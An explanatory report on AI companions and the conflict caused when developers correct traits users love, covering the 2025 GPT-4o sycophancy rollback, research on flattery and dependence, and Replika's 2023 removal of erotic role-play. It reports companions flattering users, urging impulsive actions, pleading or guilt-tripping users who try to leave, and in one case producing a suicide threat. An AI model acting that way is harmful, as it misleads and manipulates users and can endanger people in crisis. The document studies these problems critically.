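# Correcting a harmful trait in an AI companion that users love

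## How an AI companion gets its personality, and why correcting it causes conflict

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its developer sells it for that. The company Luka markets its app Replika for companionship, but many people have also become attached to ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets as a general assistant. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) quotes a woman in Massachusetts who said she "didn't go in to set up an AI companion". She first used AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food, and now has a romantic relationship with a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

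Developers revise AI companions often, and sometimes they want to remove the behaviour that users come back for. A trait is a stable tendency in how a model behaves, such as warmth, flattery or caution. A correction is a deliberate change meant to remove or weaken a harmful trait. The trait most often in dispute is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that, besides flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the resulting safety concerns. Emotional dependence, as the term is used here, is over-reliance on a chatbot that crowds out other relationships or leaves a person unable to cope without it.

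Warmth and sycophancy are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman tells her companion that her manager harshly criticized her report in front of her team, and that she will resign in the morning. A warm reply might be, "That sounds humiliating, and I'm sorry. Do you want to tell me what happened?" A sycophantic reply might be, "They never deserved you. Resign tomorrow, you'll have three offers by Friday." A reply can also be warm but honest, such as, "That sounds humiliating, and I'm sorry. I'd still hold off on resigning tonight, because last week you told me you had one month's rent saved." The sycophantic reply may well feel best at the time, but it makes an unfounded prediction. A developer has good reason to train out such predictions and leave the sympathy alone.

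The honest reply requires both a kind tone and software that stores the remark about the rent and supplies it at the right moment. Several such parts together produce what the user thinks of as a personality, and a developer can change each one separately.

### The layers of a personality

The deepest layer is the trained weights, the billions of numbers a language model uses to compute each next word. Developers first train a base model to predict a very large body of text, which leaves it able to imitate almost any voice. In post-training they fit the model to examples of good replies, then have it generate replies, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the scores partly reflect what users like to hear, this process can reward the model for agreeing with them. Updating the weights can change the model's humour, the length of its replies and its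 readiness to disagree all at once, so the replies read slightly wrong to the user even though the app and the companion's name are the same. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog note on OpenAI's article of the same title, pointed out that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already gone through five major updates since launch. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 occasions on which a platform altered or ended people's companions. In one case, Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, introduced a new model called PipSqueak 2, and users complained that their characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities.

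The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer, which the software places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. It might require short replies, or a suggestion to take a break after an hour. Developers can quickly rewrite the prompt to try to correct a trait, but this leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the trained habits remain underneath. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* names both training techniques and system prompts in describing the company's repairs. After a prompt change, users tend to notice a new or missing habit more than a new voice. Users also write their own instructions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 28 percent of surveyed people who use chatbots for personal purposes had instructed the bot on how to treat them, and 16 percent had customised its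 personality.

Stored memory is a separate set of records. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* distinguishes details a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep from information the software extracts from past chats. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that these memories are not tied to any one conversation, so deleting a chat leaves them in place. An update can change what the software records, how long it keeps those records and how well it retrieves them. OpenAI reported that a 2026 redesign raised factual recall from 67.9 to 82.8 percent, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. By contrast, Chai, another companion app, experimented with limiting visible chat history to the latest 14 days, and users objected that they went back to old conversations to resume them. Users notice stored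 memory when a reply gets a sister's name wrong or brings up something they had forgotten mentioning.

Filters are separate checks on what the user writes or the model produces, and they block or replace anything that breaks a rule. Tightening a filter doesn't change the character's manner until the conversation reaches a forbidden subject, when the user gets a refusal in the middle of a scene. Routing sends some messages to a different model from the one the user chose. ChatGPT's safety routing, for example, sends certain sensitive conversations, particularly those involving emotional distress, to reasoning models. Do and colleagues record complaints that this interrupted established conversations, which is understandable because the voice changes just when the user is upset.

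A companion's voice is also part of its personality. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reports that ChatGPT users objected in November 2026 to OpenAI retiring their favourite voice modes.

### Why the memories can survive when the companion seems gone

The memories are stored outside the model's weights, so a developer can replace the model and keep all of them. Learn Prompting's *OpenAI's Memory Improvements for ChatGPT* compares memory to a few bullet points at the top of each new page. The new model receives the same bullet points, so it can recall the dog's name and the date of the first conversation. But it may phrase them in ways the old model never would have, which can make it seem a little like a stranger.

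Identity discontinuity is a user's perception that the companion is no longer the same one after an update. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that model changes left users with a sense of rupture in the relationship. In one account, the chatbot's own replies acknowledged the break. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people build a mental picture of a particular companion from the features they find most telling. They can accept a mismatch or two, but when an update disrupts several of those features together, they are more likely to conclude that the original is gone, which leads to grief and demands for its return. This explanation still needs direct testing.

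Which layer changed also seems to affect whom users blame. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people who attributed a change to the platform's updates or censorship tended to see the companion as intact but constrained, while people who believed the companion itself had changed saw no one left to rescue. Some of these users saw the model as the companion itself, but Tait also interviewed a software engineer whose AI girlfriend runs on several language models at once.

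Users can also be wrong about why a companion changed. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026) tested four models on 2,008 synthetic conversations, measuring separately whether each kept its assigned persona and whether it could answer questions about the shared history. No combination of model and configuration did either reliably, and accuracy on the history questions averaged 44.4 percent. So a companion can drift without an update, and a complaint that it has changed does not prove that the developer changed it.

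### How many people this concerns

News reports in September 2026, including *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), said that 27 percent of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chat or social connection. The figure comes from the Elon survey, whose results Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) announced on 2 September. That description is imprecise because the percentage is of adults who use the internet, and the Center counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment, which 66 percent of those counted reported.

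*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,000 of these users, conducted in May 2026 with a margin of error of 3.68 points. Of those surveyed, 20 percent had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9 percent for romantic chat, or roughly 5 and 2 percent of adult internet users. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24 percent said they would miss it a lot.

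Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults narrower questions in February. Ten percent used chatbots for emotional support and 4 percent for companionship (The Next Web, 2026). The 4 percent figure is probably the better guide to how many people have a companion in the full sense, and it amounts to roughly ten million American adults. Most of them probably don't use a dedicated app, since 83 percent of the Elon group had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8 percent had used Character.AI.

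### Why a correction causes conflict

People who love a trait in their AI companion often also want it gone. One ChatGPT user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) named emotional dependence as the biggest concern, admitted to it ("I am not blind"), and then complained that GPT-4o's successor had no compassion or warmth. Other participants called their companions "yes men" and had to ask explicitly for criticism. The Elon figures are consistent with this, with 55 percent of the group agreeing that AI validates their feelings and 35 percent saying their bot at times agrees with them too much.

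The developer is badly placed to settle this neutrally because it made the companion that users became attached to, may profit from their attachment, and controls what happens to the companion. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Hiniker (2026) followed 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions through diaries and interviews. The companions coaxed users into longer conversations, claimed to need their care, and pushed the relationship forward. One produced a suicide threat when its user suggested ending the relationship. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it does show that some of the attachment a developer later has to handle may result from its own design choices. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), users typically have no meaningful say in model updates and no record of what changed, and companies have no obligation to preserve continuity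 between versions.

Leaving the trait alone also harms users. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Every further day would have put more people in the position of the woman with one month's rent. Complaints are a poor measure of that harm, because a user whom flattery has nudged into resigning may never trace the decision back to the chatbot, while a user who loses a beloved tone notices the same day and can post about it. Some alleged harms are far graver. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) mentions lawsuits alleging that Character.AI chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. But Do and colleagues found that anxiety, stress and suicidal expression rose in users' Reddit communities immediately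 after disruptions. A developer therefore has to weigh the harm of keeping the trait against the much more visible harm of removing it.

### Changing a trait, replacing a model, closing a service

Arguments about companions often run these events together, and the evidence from one does not carry over neatly to another.

Changing a trait leaves the companion in place with one tendency weaker or stronger. Luka's removal of erotic role-play from Replika in 2023 is an example, though Do and colleagues class it as the loss of a feature. Replacing a model removes a whole set of habits, including those nobody had criticised, and installs another. OpenAI did this in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5 and took away GPT-4o. It soon restored GPT-4o for paying users as legacy access, which lets users keep an earlier version after a new one replaces it. OpenAI is now replacing GPT-5.6, which it will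 retire on 23 December, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of the model call its successor inferior.

Replacing a model can also correct a trait. GPT-5 was reportedly both a new model and a less sycophantic one, so the grief that followed doesn't show how much users missed the flattery and how much they missed other things about GPT-4o. Do and colleagues distinguish withdrawals from model-level changes by what users can still access. They count GPT-4o's removal among the 11 withdrawals in their collection because users lost an identifiable model, and they reserve "model-level change" for four cases in which the companion stayed available.

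Closing a service ends users' conversations with the companion, and the memories are lost unless users can export them. Eight of the 11 withdrawals were closures, including that of Moxie, a companion robot for children whose maker, Embodied, ran out of funding. A closure may be unrelated to a harmful trait, or it may follow from a rule about one, such as the Chinese policy of July 2026. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported how that policy affected users.

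Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). But the planned sale would let adult users keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Accounts of users under 18 would not transfer. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October, eight months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT for the second time, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

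| Date | Episode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Luka removes erotic role-play from Replika | Do and colleagues |
| 25–28 April 2025 | OpenAI releases a more sycophantic GPT-4o and begins to withdraw it three days later | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Do and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November | Do and colleagues |
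| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT a second time | 量子位 |
| July 2026 | A Chinese policy against AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" takes effect | Sixth Tone |
| 12 October 2026 | Character.AI's parent company files for bankruptcy | *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* |
| November 2026 | OpenAI sets 23 December as the retirement date for GPT-5.6 | Qué! |
| 2 December 2026 | Character.AI announces a buyer for its platform, with a court hearing due on 7 and 8 December | *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* |

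## Deciding whether a trait is harmful or only liked

A developer can't tell from a trait's popularity whether it is good for users. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. A small group of users liked the update in testing, but four days after starting the full release, OpenAI was rolling it back.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Within days, OpenAI briefly explained that it had wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive, but had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and the replies became "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, stored memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial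 when OpenAI examined it separately, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases a user's stored memories also made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

The update then went through review, where it generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared tests. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. Neither measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some of them thought this one felt slightly off, although OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI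 gave more weight to the test results and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just started training the model to earn. A good result therefore mostly confirmed that the training had worked.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear enough that it changed the system prompt overnight as a quick fix. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B results are good.

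### Why training on approval produces flattery

The woman in the earlier example plans to resign in the morning with one month's rent saved. In post-training, the model might generate two replies to a message like hers, one that sympathises and mentions the rent and one that predicts three job offers by Friday. The reward signals score both, and the higher-scoring reply becomes more likely. If a signal comes from people's ratings, it records how a reply felt to someone who had just read it, and nobody changes the rating later when the job offers fail to arrive. Across many ratings, well-liked replies tend to agree with the user, so the model becomes more agreeable without anyone at the company wanting it to flatter users.

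In an invented example, the main reward signal scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the approval signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.54. At 50 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The order flips at about 43 percent. Three changes that each added 15 percentage points of approval weight would pass when tested alone but fail when combined, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened to it.

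Other companies' AI assistants have this problem too. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic research from 2024 that describes sycophancy as a general behaviour of AI assistants, "likely driven in part by human preference judgments".

### What flattery does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models side with the user. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. On ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed the user's actions 48 percent more often than human advisers did.

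Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person in the wrong and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a live model set up to be either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were 1.04 points more convinced that they were in the right, on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who received flattering advice.

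In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, the researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and the damage came from the endorsement. A developer who makes a companion colder but lets it keep endorsing everything therefore removes something users value for little or no benefit.

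Participants also preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. They frequently described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so at least some of this approval came from failing to recognize the sycophancy. The "dependence" in the paper's title is weaker than emotional dependence, though, since the experiments measured trust and the intention to return after a single exchange.

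*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that sycophancy does as much damage as people fear. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with critical advice, so their experiments can't show whether flattered users end up worse off than people who consult no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each decision, they stated which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an ordinary AI model, some chatted with a model told to be more sycophantic, and some consulted no AI.

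Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary model brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it was sycophantic and offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Of 249 researchers they asked for a prediction, 82 percent had expected the two sides to end up further apart, as they would if flattery pushed people further in the direction they already favour. The extra-sycophantic model removed most or all of the benefit, leaving people about as far apart as those who had no chatbot. Users also rated it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn to discount an AI model's usual level of flattery and still take in the facts it provides. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users did, which fits that explanation.

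The two sets of results are compatible. A model can contribute many facts to an investment decision, but in a quarrel it gets only one side's account, and conversations with a companion are probably more like the quarrel. Participants in both studies were also new to the chatbot, so neither study shows how well people discount flattery from a companion they have talked to every night for a year. The findings about popularity are compatible too, because people seem to like being agreed with up to a point, and ordinary models may already be close to that point.

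### Loneliness, dependence and support

Another worry is that a companion's constant availability will lead users to see less of other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, varied whether participants typed or spoke to a ChatGPT-like assistant and what kind of conversations they had, and measured loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence. None of the assigned conditions had an effect overall. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, as did those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it. But because participants chose how much to use it, loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one is better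 or worse than having none.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller, 21-day trial that did have a comparison group. The 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on human relationships, and four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the idea that companions are addictive by nature, although 183 people are too few to reveal a small effect, and people assigned a companion may respond differently from those who seek one out.

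*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The 21-day trial found no overall effect on human relationships, though three weeks may be too short for one to appear. Because the evidence is mixed, displacement of human contact would be a weak reason to remove a trait from everyone. A developer would need to find the users most at risk. Research reviewed in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) provides some evidence that heavy and emotionally dependent use can reduce human contact and deepen loneliness, particularly among people who already lack support.

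Isolated people can also gain the most. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. It also cites work suggesting that longer use can deepen their disconnection from other people. The same person can experience both relief and dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group whom other researchers call "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness and more problematic use than other users. A satisfaction survey and a dependence questionnaire would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the companion is good for them.

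In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". If the participant really has no one else, the chatbot is not currently replacing anyone, and making it less available would not give them a friend. Most regular users are probably less desperate. In a survey of 404 of them reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing to use a companion.

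People who campaigned to save GPT-4o reject the suggestion that they were attached to flattery. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) calls the model a "cognitive bridge" that helps neurodivergent people cope with an often inaccessible world. It reports a community survey of 604 people, in which 75 percent said GPT-4o had increased their real-world connections and 1 percent said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used the model as an accessibility aid, 47 percent said their therapists viewed this positively, and none reported a negative view.

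These figures can't show how GPT-4o affected its users in general. The movement published them three days before OpenAI removed the model, while campaigning to stop the removal. The sample was self-selected, and people whom the model had harmed or who had lost interest in it had little reason to take part. The therapists' opinions are second-hand. A survey of users' own impressions also can't support the release's comparison of the model's benefits with those of antidepressants. The survey is still useful evidence of what some users valued. Ninety-eight percent of respondents said that stable use of GPT-4o let them save mental energy for the rest of life, a benefit with no obvious connection to being told they are right. A good correction would keep that benefit while reducing the flattery.

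### Companions that resist a goodbye

Attachment to a companion need not be harmful in itself. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, accept that companions can relieve loneliness by making users feel heard. They object to apps that exploit this attachment, and they looked for such exploitation when users said goodbye.

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps. After four exchanges the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the companion's answer, with 200 answers collected from each app. PolyBuzz's companions tried to keep the user from leaving in 59 percent of cases, Talkie's in 57 percent, Replika's in 31 percent, Character.AI's in 26.5 percent and Chai's in 13.5 percent. Some answers suggested the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a treat for staying,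 and others implied that the companion would suffer. The widely quoted average of 37 percent covers these five apps. None of the 200 answers from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, tried to keep the user from leaving, so a companion app can evidently work without such tactics.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how such messages affect people. They asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. When Jessie replied with a neutral farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it replied "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages. The most effective reply was a hook, in which Jessie said it had one more thing to say before the user left. People then stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

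The hook kept people talking out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, and across all the manipulative answers, some of the extra messages came from anger. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had carried on, and in 75 percent of them the person had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". A developer who tracked only session length would have counted all of this as success. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app. Needy and coercive messages had the worst effects.

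Guilt had no measurable effect in this experiment, but the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion for months may well feel guilty about leaving it. The young adult in Hiniker's diary study whose companion produced a suicide threat was in a far harder position than any of these participants.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The most serious claims about GPT-4o involve users in crisis. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that GPT-4o validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI designed the model to foster dependence. Cheng and colleagues cite the suit among the cases that people have linked to sycophantic AI. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. Seven more suits over GPT-4o followed that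 month, some over suicides and others over delusions. By the end of 2025, none of the cases had reached trial, and no court had ruled on whether the model caused the harm.

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the complaint concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI fixed the update by reverting to an earlier version. If the allegations are right, the rollback removed the widely noticed flattery but left a more dangerous fault in place. A developer can check for such a fault long before a court decides on blame, but ordinary conversations won't reveal it.

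### Four questions to ask about a trait

A trait's popularity is not a good enough reason to keep it. Users' attachment alone doesn't justify removing it either, so a developer can look for four more specific problems.

| Question | How a developer could check |
|---|---|
| Does the trait mislead the user? | Compare the companion's replies with the facts, or with the judgement of people who have no stake in pleasing the user |
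| Does it displace other people? | Follow users with and without the trait for several months, and ask how much time they spend with friends and family |
| Does it fail in a crisis? | Simulate conversations about suicide, delusions or abuse, with the trait at full strength and then weakened |
| Does it lose the user's approval once explained? | Tell users what the trait does and why the app has it, then ask whether they would keep it |

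The answers should not carry equal weight. Failure in a crisis is a strong reason to correct a trait, even if the failure is rare and the trait is popular, because the result can be irreversible. Displacement of human relationships calls for more caution, since the evidence for it is mixed and some users have few relationships to displace. If users stop approving of a trait once they understand it, that is good evidence that they liked it only because they misunderstood it. Continued approval proves less, since the ChatGPT user who said "I am not blind" about emotional dependence understood the problem well and still wanted the old warmth back.

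Pleading at goodbye is the easiest case to judge. A companion that claims it will suffer if the user logs off is misleading them, because the developer has no grounds for the claim. The pleading also takes time that the user had decided to spend elsewhere, though in the experiment this was less than half a minute. It could add guilt to the distress of a user in crisis. People disliked the pleading as soon as they saw what the companion was doing. A companion can still say that it enjoyed the conversation and wish the user good night.

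Flattery is harder to judge, because the harm depends on what is at stake. Telling a hobbyist that a fairly good poem is lovely misleads them about something minor. But telling someone that they were right to cut off their sister, after hearing only their side, can lead them to lose her. That reply fails the first question, and it may fail the second as well, because Cheng and colleagues found that flattered people were less willing to repair a relationship. The April update also showed how flattery can harm users in a crisis, since OpenAI found that the model validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. It is less certain whether users would give flattery up once they understood it. Many of Cheng's participants mistook it for objectivity, which suggests that an explanation would change some minds, but the experiments didn't test this. The sensible target for correction is unearned endorsement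 on matters with consequences.

Daily check-ins are mostly harmless. Suppose a widower gets a message at eight each morning asking how he slept. The question isn't deceptive, and it may be the only one of its kind he hears all day. The message would be misleading if it added that the companion lay awake worrying about him. The developer should find out whether he still goes to his Thursday card game, and whether the software detects the risk when he answers that he doesn't want to wake up tomorrow. A cheerful scripted follow-up to that answer would be a serious failure, but the developer should fix the follow-up and keep the morning message. He should also be told if the company times the messages to bring him back to the app. If he would still want them knowing that, there is little reason to stop them.

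Romantic talk is the hardest trait to judge because so much depends on the user. An adult who knows the partner is software is not deceived by an affectionate reply, but would be if the companion claimed to have a body or promised to be there forever when the company could withdraw it next month. The evidence on displacement does not justify treating every such relationship as a substitute for a human one. Crisis behaviour matters more here than for the other traits, since a model trained to stay in character may keep playing the lover when the user starts talking about death. The developer should make sure it drops the scene at that point. If it does so reliably, and the user understands what the companion is, these four questions give little reason to remove the romance for adults.

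## Estimating how much the change will hurt users

A developer with good reason to correct a trait still has to estimate how much the correction will hurt users who are attached to that trait. Replika is the best-documented case. Its developer, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023 and restored it for existing users about seven weeks later. Researchers have since surveyed Replika users, counted their Reddit posts and asked people to imagine similar updates. A developer can use the results to predict fairly well which changes will hurt users, but can't reliably predict how many people a change will harm.

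### Replika's 2023 update

Tong (2023) reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that Replika had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. A user could make the chatbot a romantic partner for $69.99 a year. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose, and the two had "married" in the app.

Luka had some reason to intervene. One user told Vice that his Replika tried to act out a rape scene after he told it to stop. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found app reviews by people who said their Replikas had pushed them towards erotic role-play even though they had told the app they were under age. But Luka had also encouraged the behaviour, with advertisements promising "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". Its former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Tong that the company put more emphasis on sexual content once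 it saw that this could raise subscriptions. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, disputed that the company had lured users with promises of sex.

In its emergency order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that Replika did not check users' ages and gave children unsuitable replies. It ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, but did not tell it to remove erotic role-play. Luka blocked the app in Italy and, at about the same time, removed erotic role-play worldwide. Kuyda said that the removal had nothing to do with the order, and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards, with a limit of "PG-13 romance". The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), which fined Luka, gives reason to doubt that the removal was completely unrelated to the order. It records a March 2023 letter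 in which Luka listed new limits on sexual conversations among its responses to the order.

Users found out about the change when their companions refused them. According to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*, Luka published no patch notes. Kuyda mentioned "additional safety measures and filters" in a post but didn't say what they were. Companions that had once joined in readily now answered "Let's do something we're both comfortable with" or "let's change the subject". Some users told Vice that their Replikas no longer seemed to remember who they were. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines.

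The wording of the refusals probably made things worse. *We Share an Unbreakable Bond* (Rocha, 2025) examines how members of a Replika forum tell their companion's voice from that of its maker, Luka. Members found a companion most real when its language was informal, emotional and particular to them, and they taught one another to spot and avoid the stock lines Luka had scripted. A stock line in the middle of an intimate scene could therefore sound to some users like a stranger interrupting, while others heard it as their partner rejecting them.

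Then the behaviour became erratic. Within days some role-play returned, and Butterworth saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again. Users also complained that ordinary conversation had got worse. Luka said it had found and fixed several bugs in the new filters, and it was also moving the app to a new language model. Replika's users therefore lost a valued activity and also went through blunt refusals, official silence, weeks of inconsistency and perhaps a general drop in quality. Measurements of their distress reflect the combined effect of all this, so a developer that makes a similar change openly and cleanly might cause less harm.

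Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports that in late March Kuyda announced in a Facebook post that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. She acknowledged that for many users "this abrupt change was incredibly hurtful". People who joined later did not get the option, and Luka planned a separate app for romance. The reversal presumably spared many users further distress, but it also means nobody saw how they would have coped with a permanent removal.

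### How close users feel, and what they expect to mourn

De Freitas, who also ran the experiments on companions' goodbyes, studied the Replika episode with colleagues in a working paper. They first asked 101 Replika users to rate their satisfaction, support and closeness in several relationships. Users rated closeness by choosing one of seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last. On all three measures, Replika scored above a close friend and below a close family member.

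The participants were devoted users whom the researchers recruited from Replika's online communities, and 72 percent had monthly subscriptions. They felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests that many were rather withdrawn. The result reasonably describes the people an update is likely to hurt most, but someone who opens the app twice a month may feel nothing similar.

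The researchers then asked another 120 users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale of how much users expected to mourn each loss, their Replika scored 64, a favourite game character 55 and a favourite brand 47. Only a pet scored higher than Replika, at 75. But users expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika, with both scoring about 75. A developer that asked users only whether an update would disappoint them could easily conclude that they saw the companion as just another app.

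Luka's chief executive helped the researchers post this survey in Replika's official forums, so it too reached mainly committed users. The researchers also asked about losing the companion entirely, whereas most corrections leave it in place. The answers may therefore overstate how much users would grieve if the companion only stopped flattering them.

### Why a changed companion can feel like a lost one

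After the February update, Replika's companions kept the same names and faces, but many users grieved. Identity discontinuity, the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual, would explain why.

The idea comes from research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* summarises five experiments by the psychologists Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols. They found that memories of one's life and emotions matter a good deal, but that the traits that shape how a person treats others matter most, especially moral character. If an old friend recovered from an illness with poor eyesight and no memory for names, most people would say he was still their friend. If he came back with a perfect memory and a cruel streak, they might well say he was no longer the man they knew. One plausible reason is that people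 use a friend's character to predict how he will treat them, and a friendship depends on that.

To an engineer, a filter on sexual content is a small change, but a user sees an affectionate partner start refusing affection. In another experiment by De Freitas and his colleagues, people judged that removing erotic role-play or making a companion cold disrupted its identity more than removing its facial expressions.

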